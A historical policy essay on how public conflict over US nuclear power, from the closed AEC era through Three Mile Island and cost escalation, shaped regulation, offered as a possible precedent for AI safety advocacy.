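# The Anti-Nuclear Movement as a Precedent: Does Mass Conflict over a Technology Produce Blunt Restrictions, and Should AI Safety Expect Them?

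## How was nuclear power governed before the public fought over it?

A few experts and officials managed nuclear power among themselves until the late 1960s, when the anti-nuclear movement began to contest it in courts, state politics, referendums and street protests. The movement brought together residents near planned power stations, scientists, environmental groups and, later, political parties. Over the same period, regulators tightened their rules, reactors became more expensive, and construction stalled in several countries.

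Some people who work on policy for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) cite this history as a warning to AI safety advocates, the people and groups who seek policy to reduce severe risks from such systems. They direct it especially at advocates who want to involve the public in the conflict. They argue that widening conflict over nuclear power led to cruder rules, that these rules stalled construction, and that AI would follow the same course.

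Each step in this argument could be wrong even if the others are right. Officials under public pressure might write better rules than they wrote in private. Utilities might stop ordering reactors because they have become a poor investment, regardless of the rules. And the whole argument could be true of nuclear power but still be a bad guide to AI. Judging any of this requires a baseline. The United States in the 1950s and early 1960s provides one, because hardly anyone outside the government and the industry had a say in how nuclear power was governed.

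### The closed circle

In 1946 Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly run by a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, find that the need for electricity was a minor reason for the change, and that legislators cared more about staying ahead of Britain and the Soviet Union and showing that the atom had peaceful uses.

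Under the 1954 law, the AEC had to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these jobs were incompatible inside one agency, and that the AEC gradually lost its credibility on safety by combining them. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The staff drafted radiation rules carefully, from the best science they had, and the AEC never promised that accidents couldn't happen. But safety was largely a matter of judgment, and AEC officials were readier to assume that open safety questions would be answered than that anyone would build reactors. According to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), this arrangement ended in October 1974, when President Ford signed a law that split the AEC and gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear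 Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Congress oversaw the AEC through a single committee of nine senators and nine representatives, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee's pamphlet on its own powers (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974) explains that every bill on atomic energy had by law to go to it, that the AEC had to keep it fully informed, and that no other joint committee of Congress could recommend legislation. A legislator who disliked nuclear policy therefore had almost nowhere else to take a bill. From 1963 the committee also reviewed the AEC's entire budget. It did much of its work in closed session, though by 1974 it held most of its hearings in public. Lanouette (1985), a journalist who wrote often on atomic energy, adds that its offices were hard to find and guarded by armed police.

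The industry was small too. Two vendors, General Electric and Westinghouse, led the market. Their customers were electric utilities, monopolies that earned a guaranteed return under state commissions and could pass most costs on to ratepayers. Even so, utilities hesitated to buy reactors until the vendors offered fixed prices. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a "turnkey" plant at Oyster Creek, ready to operate, for a fixed $66 million, and expected to lose money on it. Westinghouse followed. By Walker and Wellock's count, utilities bought four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. The vendors lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they withdrew the offer. The risk then fell on plant owners and ratepayers, as the free-market think tank AIER (2026) points out.

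Liability had been the other obstacle. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor. Early in 1957, an accident study for the Joint Committee described a serious accident as a remote possibility but estimated that the worst case would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. A General Electric manager told the committee that without government cover his company would stop work on a plant it was already building. In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million in government cover to the private insurance and limited victims' total compensation to $560 million unless Congress voted more. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid an open-ended commitment. The total limit was 8 percent of the property damage in the study's worst case. Congress has extended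 the act several times, most recently in 2024, according to AIER.

Nearly everyone in this circle agreed that the country should have reactors, but they disagreed over who should build them and how quickly. In 1956 two Democrats on the Joint Committee tried to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and coal companies, vendors and utilities lobbied successfully against the bill. Anderson, who chaired the committee, and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC, also had a bitter personal feud.

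### Meltdowns, money and the two-step licence

A reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which raises steam to drive a generator. Shutting the reactor down stops the splitting, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and water has to carry that heat away. If a large cooling pipe breaks and the emergency cooling also fails, the fuel core can melt, an accident called a meltdown. The molten fuel may then get through the steel vessel around it, leaving the containment building, the heavy outer shell, as the last barrier. Experts were confident that containment would hold for small early reactors. But by October 1967 reactors were growing much larger, and that month an AEC task force concluded that containment might not hold if emergency cooling failed. From then on, public safety depended on preventing a meltdown.

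Most of the money in a nuclear plant goes into building it. In the early 1950s the utility Commonwealth Edison estimated that nuclear capacity would cost $277 per kilowatt to install, compared with $77 for coal. Running the plant is cheap by comparison. Lanouette reports that in the mid-1980s the two reactors at St. Lucie, in Florida, made electricity for 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a sixth of the cost at the same company's oil-fired plants. He chose St. Lucie as a success story, so the ratio overstates the industry's usual advantage.

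The owner of a reactor under construction needs a great deal of capital early, pays interest on it, and usually earns nothing until the plant runs. Lanouette estimated that, at 1985 interest and inflation rates, stretching construction from eight years to twelve could add 40 percent to a plant's cost. Anyone able to delay a reactor could therefore do its owner serious financial harm, even without winning an argument about safety.

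Licensing had two stages, and either could delay a plant. A utility first applied for a construction permit. The AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the site and the design, and the commissioners granted the permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. They did not require final technical data at this stage. Once the plant was complete, the AEC checked it against the safety requirements, including any questions it had left open, and issued an operating licence. The AEC defended this sequence by arguing that designs were changing fast and the country wanted reactors soon. It also meant that an owner had spent most of the money before learning whether it could operate the plant. Much later, the NRC offered a single combined licence as an alternative.

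Licensing was slowing before mass protest began. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Walker and Wellock attribute the delays to the surge in reactor orders and the safety problems of much larger designs. So at least some of the delay that people later blamed on protesters came from the industry's own rapid growth.

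### Bringing in the audience

*Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) offers a general explanation of why a circle like this one comes under strain. If Tom and Dick are in conflict and Harry steps in, the conflict changes whatever Harry does, because a change in the number of participants always changes the balance of forces. Schattschneider called the extent of participation the scope of conflict. Whoever is winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, and can often fix the result in advance by controlling who takes part. The losers do better to appeal to public authority. Notes at adambrown.info on his later book, *The Semisovereign People*, illustrate the point with a street fight in which a crowd gathers and the man who is losing says something to get the crowd on his side.

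The first big dispute over reactor safety fits this pattern closely. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it uses, and engineers had little experience with the type. The safeguards committee privately told the AEC that it didn't have enough information to assure it that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit anyway, adding the word "conditional" to it.

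At each step, the losing side brought in someone new. The dissenter, Thomas Murray, had already disclosed the experts' conclusions at a House budget hearing and taken them to Senator Anderson, who told the governor of Michigan. The AEC refused to give the governor a copy of the report, and offered the Joint Committee one only if it would keep the contents confidential. Then the United Auto Workers sued on behalf of its members in the area.

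The dispute didn't stop the reactor. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the law gave the AEC wide discretion. (Fermi 1 suffered a core melt in 1966, three months after it started up, and never produced reliable power.) But the dispute did change procedure. Anderson, who supported nuclear power, attached three reforms to the insurance bill that the AEC badly wanted. They wrote the existing safeguards committee into law, made its reports on licensing cases public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them to save the insurance. According to Lanouette, citizens' right to intervene in licensing cases and take their objections to court originated in this episode. Opponents of nuclear power used those rights in the 1970s.

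Schattschneider presented all this as a way of looking at politics, and said that such a viewpoint can't be proved. His claim is also weaker than the warning about AI requires. He argued that widening a conflict changes who is likely to win, but he didn't address whether it makes the resulting rules cruder. He did observe that procedures with room for delay tend to widen a conflict because they give people occasions to agitate, and the two-step licence had plenty of room for delay.

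Two later political scientists, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, built on the same insight to explain why a policy can sit still for decades and then lurch. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, made nuclear power their fullest case and planned to test the account against long runs of press and congressional records. Their account turns on three terms:

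- A **policy monopoly** is a small, stable group that controls both the decisions on a subject and the way people understand it. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, quotes their two conditions: an institution that limits access to policymaking, and a powerful idea that supports the institution. The AEC and the Joint Committee, with the peaceful atom as their idea, met both.
- A **policy image** is the common public understanding of a policy, part fact and part feeling. Strauss supplied the famous one in 1954, when he said that nuclear electricity might become "too cheap to meter". Walker and Wellock call the remark a flight of fancy that neither the AEC nor the industry shared, since both knew what reactors cost. An image can thus do well in public while the insiders privately doubt it.
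- A **venue** is an institution with the power to decide an issue. When the auto workers got nowhere with the AEC and went to court, they were trying a second venue.

A subject's public image and the venues where it is decided affect each other. As long as people think a subject is technical and dull, they leave it to specialists. Once they see it as dangerous, judges, governors and other legislators have a reason to take it up, and each new venue brings the new image to another audience. But Cairney cautions that no government can attend to everything at once, so most policy stays with small groups of specialists, and a closed group can survive within a much noisier debate. Outside attention can therefore break a group's monopoly over policy, but it doesn't always do so.

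### When is a restriction blunt?

People who dislike a rule tend to call it crude, and people who like it call it prudent, so the claim that public conflict makes rules cruder is hard to check without some agreed yardstick. A blunt restriction limits a whole activity and takes little account of how risky each case is. Three tests bring this out:

1. **Does it distinguish high risk from low?** In the 1960s the AEC informally refused to allow reactors inside cities but was open to suburban sites. That rule at least tracked how many people an accident could reach.
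2. **Is its cost in proportion to the harm it prevents?** The cost includes delay, and whatever people burn or build instead.
3. **Can people undo it when the evidence changes?** A temporary halt with a review date passes more easily than a regulatory ratchet, in which officials keep adding requirements and rarely remove any.

Strictness is a different property. Refusing a permit for one dangerous reactor is as strict as a decision can be, but it may still pass all three tests.

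Real rules often give a mixed result, as the radiation limits of the closed period did. In 1934 an American expert committee recommended that workers receive no more than 0.1 roentgen a day. By 1948 its successor had halved the limit. In the late 1950s, during a public quarrel over fallout from weapons tests, the experts cut it again, to an average of 5 rem a year (for X-rays a rem equals a roentgen), and the AEC put the new figure into force in 1961. The limits did distinguish between groups, since members of the public could receive only a tenth of a worker's dose. Whether they were proportionate is much harder to judge, because the experts said they had no evidence that the old levels had been dangerous, and nobody knew much about the effects of low doses. The limits could be undone, since the committees could revise them whenever they liked, but both times they lowered them. Specialists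 made the first cut without a public campaign behind it. Walker and Wellock attribute the second to both public concern and new scientific findings.

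## How did nuclear power move from experts into mass politics?

During the dispute over fallout from bomb tests in the late 1950s, newspapers and politicians began to debate how much harm small doses of radiation do, a question previously left to scientists and doctors. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history that the NRC sponsored, traces the later fear of reactors directly to that dispute. Fallout dropped out of the news after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere, but the worry about low doses remained.

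### One site at a time

In the early 1960s residents fought three planned reactors, at Ravenswood in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California, and helped to stop all of them. Historians differ on what bothered them most. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, describes the first protests as a defence of scenery in which safety rarely came up. Walker reports that critics of all three plants cited radioactive contamination, along with crowding in New York and earthquakes in California. Either way, they objected to particular sites, and nuclear power in general still had a good reputation, even on the left. Del Pero notes that the Port Huron Statement, the 1962 manifesto of Students for a Democratic Society, imagined smaller and more humane cities running on nuclear energy.

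Utilities then began ordering reactors by the dozen. Most of the new plants met little or no opposition, but a few ran into trouble over warm water. A large nuclear plant needs about 50 percent more cooling water than a fossil-fuel plant of the same capacity, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), and it returns that water to the lake or river hotter than before. In 1968 David Comey, who taught Soviet studies at Cornell University, organised a campaign that halted a reactor on nearby Cayuga Lake. The industry slowly and reluctantly started building cooling towers and ponds at inland sites. By then the dispute had weakened one of its best selling points, that reactors did less harm to the environment than coal.

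John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were more awkward opponents for the AEC because they worked at its own Livermore laboratory. From 1969 they argued in articles, in books and at licensing hearings that the radiation released by reactors in normal operation raised cancer and genetic risks. Some scientists who agreed with them spoke of tens of thousands of cancer deaths a year. Most radiation specialists thought such figures went far beyond the evidence, but they couldn't offer proof either. In 1971 the AEC proposed stricter limits on radiation from reactors. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* calls this a retreat. The proposed rule was fairly narrow and targeted the releases that Gofman and Tamplin had complained about.

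Local objectors were less successful. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* followed a citizens' group on Long Island whose lawyer, Irving Like, expected to lose before the licensing board and was collecting grounds for an appeal. The magazine described his opponents as a self-serving network of the AEC, the Joint Committee, reactor and fuel suppliers, banks and utilities. This was an outsider's view of roughly what Baumgartner and Jones later called a policy monopoly.

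### The courts and the cooling systems

Anthony Roisman, a lawyer for environmental groups, had a stronger law to use than the auto workers had in the Fermi 1 case. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of what it approved. The AEC read this duty narrowly, and its rules allowed licensing boards to ignore environmental questions that nobody raised. Roisman's clients challenged those rules over two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

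In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC now had to weigh environmental effects itself in each case, even if no one objected, and the ruling covered every plant under construction or under review. The judges had found a duty that lay outside the AEC's expertise on reactors, which they did not question. Opponents could now go to court whenever the agency seemed to neglect that duty.

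James Schlesinger became chairman of the AEC the following month. In October he told an industry meeting in Florida that the agency would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles. He also enlarged the regulatory staff considerably. Some observers praised him, but a better-run AEC would not satisfy critics who wanted reactors closed.

The next dispute was over the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating core. With containment in doubt for large reactors, safety depended heavily on these systems. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water failed to reach the mock core. The AEC issued interim standards, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that had begun at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968, said they weren't good enough. The UCS had only two or three hundred members, and most of its work on reactors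 came from two of them, the physicist Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford, a graduate student in economics.

In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened a national hearing on emergency cooling, partly to avoid arguing the same point at one plant after another. The hearing ran into the summer of 1973. Intervenors, the outside parties admitted to contest a case, could question the experts, and several specialists from the AEC's own laboratories turned out to share their doubts. Walker thinks the controversy raised the critics' standing because it made supporters of nuclear power admit uncertainties, sometimes against their will.

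At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the standards. Among other changes, it cut the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal cladding in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. This fits poorly with the claim that conflict makes rules cruder, because an adversarial public hearing had produced a precise engineering limit on a specific danger. Ian Forbes, a prominent critic who had co-written the UCS's 1971 attack, decided by 1974 that the AEC had dealt with the problem, and he became a defender of nuclear power. But the conflict kept growing, because Kendall and Ford had already taken it elsewhere.

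### Ralph Nader enters

Kendall and Ford were disappointed by how little press the cooling dispute had received. In November 1972 they asked Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate known for his car safety campaign, to join them. Like Schattschneider's man who is losing a street fight and calls to the crowd, they were deliberately bringing in outsiders. Within weeks Nader told about three million viewers of a television talk show that the risks of reactors outweighed their benefits. About forty reporters came to the press conference the three men held in January 1973. Two years after Kendall and Ford approached him, 750 people attended Nader's first "Critical Mass" conference.

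Nader also changed what the campaign was asking for. At the January press conference he supported the UCS's demands that work stop on plants in the early stages of construction until the safety questions were answered, and that other plants run at reduced power, in some cases half. By the November 1974 conference he wanted all construction to end and existing plants to close as fast as possible. When Kendall told the same audience that he opposed an immediate moratorium (a temporary halt) and preferred sharp restrictions with a gradual phase-out, people groaned. The UCS had recruited Nader to win attention for a technical problem, and was now on the moderate wing of a movement it had helped build.

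Larger organisations also took up the issue. The Sierra Club, with 140,000 members, had avoided a general position on nuclear power for years, which caused a serious internal split, before its board voted for a moratorium in 1974. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a group of environmental lawyers founded in 1969, spent a growing share of its money on nuclear cases. Del Pero connects this growing involvement to a wider loss of faith in experts and politicians during the 1960s, but also blames some of the industry's trouble with the public on utilities overselling their product.

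### The circle comes apart

By 1973 almost everyone involved wanted to break up the AEC. President Nixon proposed it that June, mainly to gather federal energy programmes into one agency and increase supply. Moving safety regulation to a separate body was more or less a by-product. The nuclear industry hoped that an independent regulator would restore public confidence and issue licences faster. The AEC also supported the break-up, and Dixy Lee Ray, who had succeeded Schlesinger as its chairman, testified in favour. The House passed the bill by 355 votes to 24.

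The bill had more difficulty in the Senate because the venue changed. It concerned the organisation of government, so it went to a subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff, a frequent critic of the AEC. Ribicoff heard from Daniel Ford, who complained that the same people would go on regulating under a new name, and from Roisman, who described how little money intervenors had compared with utilities. The Senate added a provision to help pay for intervenors' cases. But the insiders still had some power. Chet Holifield, a former chairman of the Joint Committee who was steering the bill through the House, was so angry that he refused for more than a month to appoint negotiators, and he got the provision removed.

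The 1974 law was only partly a victory for the movement. The NRC opened in January 1975 with a staff of about 2,000, nearly all of them from the AEC. Its first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, promised that he and his colleagues would be umpires without "pompons in our hands". In April the NRC infuriated the industry by postponing a decision on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. When it promised in November to decide faster, its critics concluded that nothing had changed.

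Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, less than three years after the AEC ended, and divided its jurisdiction among several committees. This ended the Joint Committee's control over nuclear bills.

Giving people more places to object mattered partly because regulators had trouble answering the objections. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed a sample of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. Cohen blamed a basic weakness in both the AEC and the NRC, which couldn't settle how much risk society should accept. People could raise this question at hearings, and engineering evidence alone could not settle it. According to the Department of Energy historians Holl, Anders and Buck, the debate also shifted from the government's role in encouraging the industry in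 the 1950s to safety, waste and the breeder reactor by the 1970s.

### Experts in public disagreement

Most experts did not turn against nuclear power. In April 1975 a committee of the American Physical Society finished a year-long study of reactor safety and found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, though it wanted major safety work to continue, according to the F.A.S. Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975). That August the UCS delivered a petition for a drastic cut in reactor construction, signed by about 2,300 of the roughly 16,000 people it had approached. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, answered with a petition in favour of coal and nuclear power, which more than 32,000 people signed. The counts partly reflect who belonged to each network and are poor evidence of who was right,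 but they suggest that a minority of dissenters was enough to turn a technical consensus into a public argument.

A few dissenters had far more influence than their numbers suggest. In early 1976 three engineers left General Electric's nuclear division, calling nuclear power a "technological monster". Around the same time Robert Pollard, who managed safety reviews at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), resigned over two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City. Minutes after handing in his notice, he filmed an interview for the television programme *60 Minutes*, which had about 23 million viewers. The crew then surprised the NRC's chairman, William Anders, in his office.

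The *New York Times* put its first story about Pollard on page 62. After the broadcast it ran front-page stories about him two days in a row, then an editorial calling for Indian Point 2 to close until his concerns were addressed. The NRC investigated and found that its staff had considered his objections and disagreed with them, by which time Pollard was working for the UCS.

### Ballots, state law and occupation

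Voters had been a possible ally for opponents of nuclear power since at least 1970, when citizens of Eugene, Oregon, voted to delay a planned reactor for four years. The big test came in June 1976, when Californians voted on Proposition 15, a measure to stop new plants, reduce the output of existing ones and eventually close them. Opponents of nuclear power had gathered 400,000 signatures for it. Both sides exaggerated during the campaign. One leaflet for the measure claimed that Californians were already committed to a million deaths from radiation, while the measure's opponents predicted economic collapse. The industry spent heavily, and the measure lost by two to one. In November, voters in six more states rejected restrictions by clear margins.

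But shortly before the June vote, the California legislature passed a law, signed by Governor Jerry Brown, that barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. Federal law reserves radiation safety to the NRC, so California defended the law as protection against economic risk, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Legislators could present it as the moderate alternative to Proposition 15, which was true for existing plants. But it was nearly as severe for new plants, because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository for used reactor fuel.

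The California law is the clearest blunt restriction to come out of the conflict before 1979. It treats safe and dangerous designs alike. It can be lifted once a stated condition is met, but no company that wants to build a reactor in the state can meet that condition by itself. The legislature enacted this lasting restriction during the campaign over a harsher ballot measure, which voters rejected by a large majority. The public therefore did not always favor cruder measures than legislators did, though it was not reliably more careful either. In 1978, 63 percent of voters in Montana approved strict limits on nuclear power, although the state had no nuclear plants.

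Some opponents stopped waiting for officials or voters to act and began occupying reactor sites. The Clamshell Alliance, a New England coalition committed to non-violence, held small occupations in 1976 at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where a utility planned two reactors. In May 1977 about 2,000 people came, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them for trespassing. The utility kept building. Activists in Indiana, Oklahoma, Missouri, Alabama and California took up similar tactics. Nader predicted that these tactics would spread wherever people had "no more formal way to protest", but opponents were using them even though, by 1977, they had won access to courts, hearings, legislatures and ballots.

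### Counting the attention

Baumgartner and Jones wanted to show with data that a closed policy circle can collapse in this way. They coded material from the *New York Times* and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of popular magazines, and followed Congress through an index of its documents. They also collected figures on interest groups, share prices and regulation. In a later methods chapter, *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson single out congressional hearings and the magazine index as what they used to trace attention since the Second World War.

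They expected every policy to have competing images but public discussion to focus mostly on one at a time, so that a change can look very sudden. They also argued that an issue can spread through a wave of enthusiasm, which brings in supporters who build institutions to suit themselves, or through a wave of criticism, which brings in opponents who look for other institutions. Nuclear power went through both. By their dating, Americans in 1955 believed that reactors would make electricity too cheap to meter, and two decades later were just as firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous and "somehow devious". That puts the reversal around 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

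The date is plausible for the news media and Congress, but too early for the public. In August 1975 the pollster Louis Harris found 63 percent of Americans in favour of expanding nuclear power and 19 percent against. A Gallup poll in June 1976 helps explain the gap: 71 percent said that building more plants was at least somewhat important, while 40 percent wanted existing plants to cut back until regulators imposed stricter safety rules. Some people must have wanted more reactors while distrusting the existing ones, which is a more sensible position than "devious" suggests.

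Fear was certainly spreading under that support. In the 1975 Harris poll, 39 percent thought that a failure at a plant could cause a massive nuclear explosion, which reactor fuel cannot do. In 1978 two groups in Oregon, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power first among thirty sources of deadly risk, ahead of smoking and cars. (Neither group was a cross-section of the country.)

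The growth in public attention to nuclear power is easier to date than the change in opinion. Walker cites an estimate that printed coverage of nuclear issues grew by 400 percent between 1972 and 1976. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, describe congressional and regulatory hearings becoming more numerous as opinion grew more negative, but they wrote in the early 1980s, so their account can't separate the years before the Three Mile Island accident from the years after it.

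The model fits less well abroad. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applied it to fifty years of British nuclear policy and found some support for the idea that image and venue influence each other. It also found that the model gives a weak account of events from outside the political system, international influences, and social norms and cultural values. The first weakness matters for the American case as well, because the next big change in opinion there began with a valve failure at Three Mile Island.

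### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a new reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, stopped running. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have, but then stuck open. A control-room light suggested that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started by itself. About half the core melted.

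Both sides in the 1972–73 hearings could have claimed some vindication from the accident at Three Mile Island. The emergency cooling system came on, but operators turned it down. The hearings had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas the accident was a small leak made worse by human error. Critics had long warned about operators' mistakes, and the industry had answered that its backup systems allowed for them.

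The containment building held, but the plant released radioactive gases, mostly xenon, and a very small amount of radioactive iodine. Federal agencies estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, less than that from a chest X-ray. Walker calls the accident a severe crisis but says it released too little radiation to seriously threaten the neighbours' health.

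Officials' statements to the neighbours were much more alarming, mainly because they kept changing. On the first day, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor passed on the company's assurance that everything was under control, then told reporters a few hours later that the company had misled him about how complicated the situation was. On Thursday an NRC official announced that the danger was over for people off the site. On Friday, after officials misunderstood a radiation reading, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left. Over the weekend NRC experts worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and by Sunday they had worked out that it couldn't. People could see that the authorities didn't know what was going on, even if they had no opinion on low-dose radiation.

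Many of those people already had a story to fit the news into. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller starring Jane Fonda as a television reporter who witnesses a near-meltdown, had opened in more than 600 cinemas on 16 March. In the film, a utility lies about the danger and has an honest engineer shot. A physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable, and the real accident happened in that state. Columbia Pictures said that within two weeks the film had earned more than any other it had released outside a holiday period. The film probably made the utility's denials harder to believe, but nobody has a good way to separate its effect on opinion from that of the accident, which came twelve days after it opened.

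Political scientists call a sudden and visible event like the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 a focusing event, and writers on AI often call it a "warning shot". Mass conflict over nuclear power began before the accident. By then, opponents had been using environmental law in court for almost eight years, seven states had voted on restrictions in 1976, and the mass arrests at Seabrook were nearly two years old. The AEC and the Joint Committee no longer existed, and utilities had ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978. But until the accident, more Americans had always sided with the industry than with its opponents.

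| When | What pollsters asked about | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1960 | Using atomic power to make electricity | 64% | 6% |
| August 1975 | Expanding nuclear power | 63% | 19% |
| Before the accident | Building more nuclear plants | about 60% | about 30% |
| Just after the accident | Building more nuclear plants | about 45% | about 45% |

The questions differ, so small changes between the rows mean little. But over nearly twenty years of local disputes, lawsuits and television appearances, opposition rose about fivefold while support hardly fell. On these figures, the movement mostly won over people who had held no opinion. The accident, by contrast, reduced support within weeks.

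Support for nuclear power partly recovered within a few months, then fell again, in part because a public report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage.

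## How did tighter regulation raise the cost of American reactors?

Reactors had become much more expensive well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, put the average cost of plants that entered service in 1976 at $560 per kilowatt, 136 percent more than in 1972. Construction prices in general rose by 49 percent over those four years. They calculated that construction prices and interest rates alone would have raised nuclear costs by about 60 percent. Only three reactors entered service in 1976, so the exact figure means little, but the ten that entered service in 1975 had also cost far more than earlier ones.

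The industry usually attributes the rise in costs to a regulatory ratchet, in which requirements accumulate. It's easy to see how this could raise costs, but much harder to say how much of the increase it caused, and harder still to say how much of the ratchet came from public pressure.

### One requirement at a time

In the emergency cooling dispute, regulation began to tighten because of an ordinary engineering concern. After the failed tests in Idaho, the AEC wrote new cooling standards. In June 1971 the trade magazine *Electrical World* reported that the standards would delay five plants under construction and add $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor. Engineers call a new requirement a backfit when it applies to a plant that is already designed, under construction or operating.

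The new standards added $4 million to the cost of a large plant, a little over 1 percent of the roughly $300 million ($300 per kilowatt) that utilities building reactors in 1971 expected to pay. Over the next two years, the AEC also required changes to water intakes, noise control and other equipment that added about $12 million per plant. In 1974 the AEC estimated that safety and environmental changes ordered between 1971 and 1973 accounted for about $90 million of the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant.

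Changing a reactor's design costs more once the plant is partly built. The AEC granted construction permits before it had final technical data, so companies often poured concrete while engineers were still drawing the systems that would go inside. An extra cooling pipe then needed space, steel supports, anchors in walls that might already be standing, and cables for its valves and instruments. If the pipe got in the way of something else, engineers had to move that too, and inspectors had to check all of it.

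Skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, according to interviews cited in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), because they lacked materials or tools, crowded into the same work areas, or had to wait for a crew from another trade. Bad management causes lost time like this on any building site, but frequent redesign makes it worse, because nobody can properly order parts or schedule crews for a design that is about to change.

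Redesign and idle labour both lengthen construction. Montgomery and Quirk found that a reactor entering service in 1967 had taken about five years to license and build, and one entering service in 1976 about nine. The owner paid interest throughout. During a delay, the regulator might also find another problem and issue another requirement, so late plants tended to need more backfits than plants finished on time.

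Some backfits followed alarming discoveries. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems because the cables for main and backup equipment ran close together. The NRC later made owners separate or shield such cables, and it had good reason to include plants that were already running.

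### An illustration: what five extra years cost

Suppose a utility builds a plant with an overnight cost of $2 billion, meaning what it would cost if the utility could build it at once and pay no interest. The utility spends the money evenly over T years and finances it at an annual rate r. A dollar spent in the first month gathers interest for almost the whole period, and a dollar spent in the last month gathers almost none. Adding up all the dollars with continuous compounding gives:

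final cost = overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 10 percent interest, the plant costs about $2.90 billion if construction takes seven years and $3.87 billion if it takes twelve. Interest alone makes the slower project a third more expensive.

The timing of the delay also matters. If the utility finishes in seven years and then waits five more for permission to operate, it pays interest on the whole $2.90 billion during the wait, and the bill grows to $4.78 billion.

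| Schedule | Final cost at 10% | Final cost at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years of even spending | $2.90 billion | $2.31 billion |
| Twelve years of even spending | $3.87 billion | $2.57 billion |
| Seven years of even spending, then five years idle | $4.78 billion | $2.82 billion |

The table includes a 4 percent column because high interest rates in the 1970s partly reflected high inflation. A utility that repays a loan in dollars worth less than those it borrowed has lost less than the figure at the higher rate suggests. Slow construction raises the cost at either rate, but at 4 percent, taking twelve years instead of seven adds only 11 percent.

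Real utilities faced conditions closer to those in the first column. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with 35 percent for those begun a decade earlier. Regulation can't account for all of that increase, since regulators did not set interest rates or cause every delay. *Electrical World* estimated that 36 percent of the reactors under construction were delayed during 1974, mostly by the utilities themselves, which postponed them by an average of two years because demand had weakened or money was short.

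### Why few requirements came off

A regulator who drops a requirement risks being personally blamed if an accident follows, but is unlikely to be questioned for keeping one that makes electricity slightly more expensive for forty years. Regulators would face this risk even without a protest movement, though a movement with lawyers and allies in Congress makes them more aware of it.

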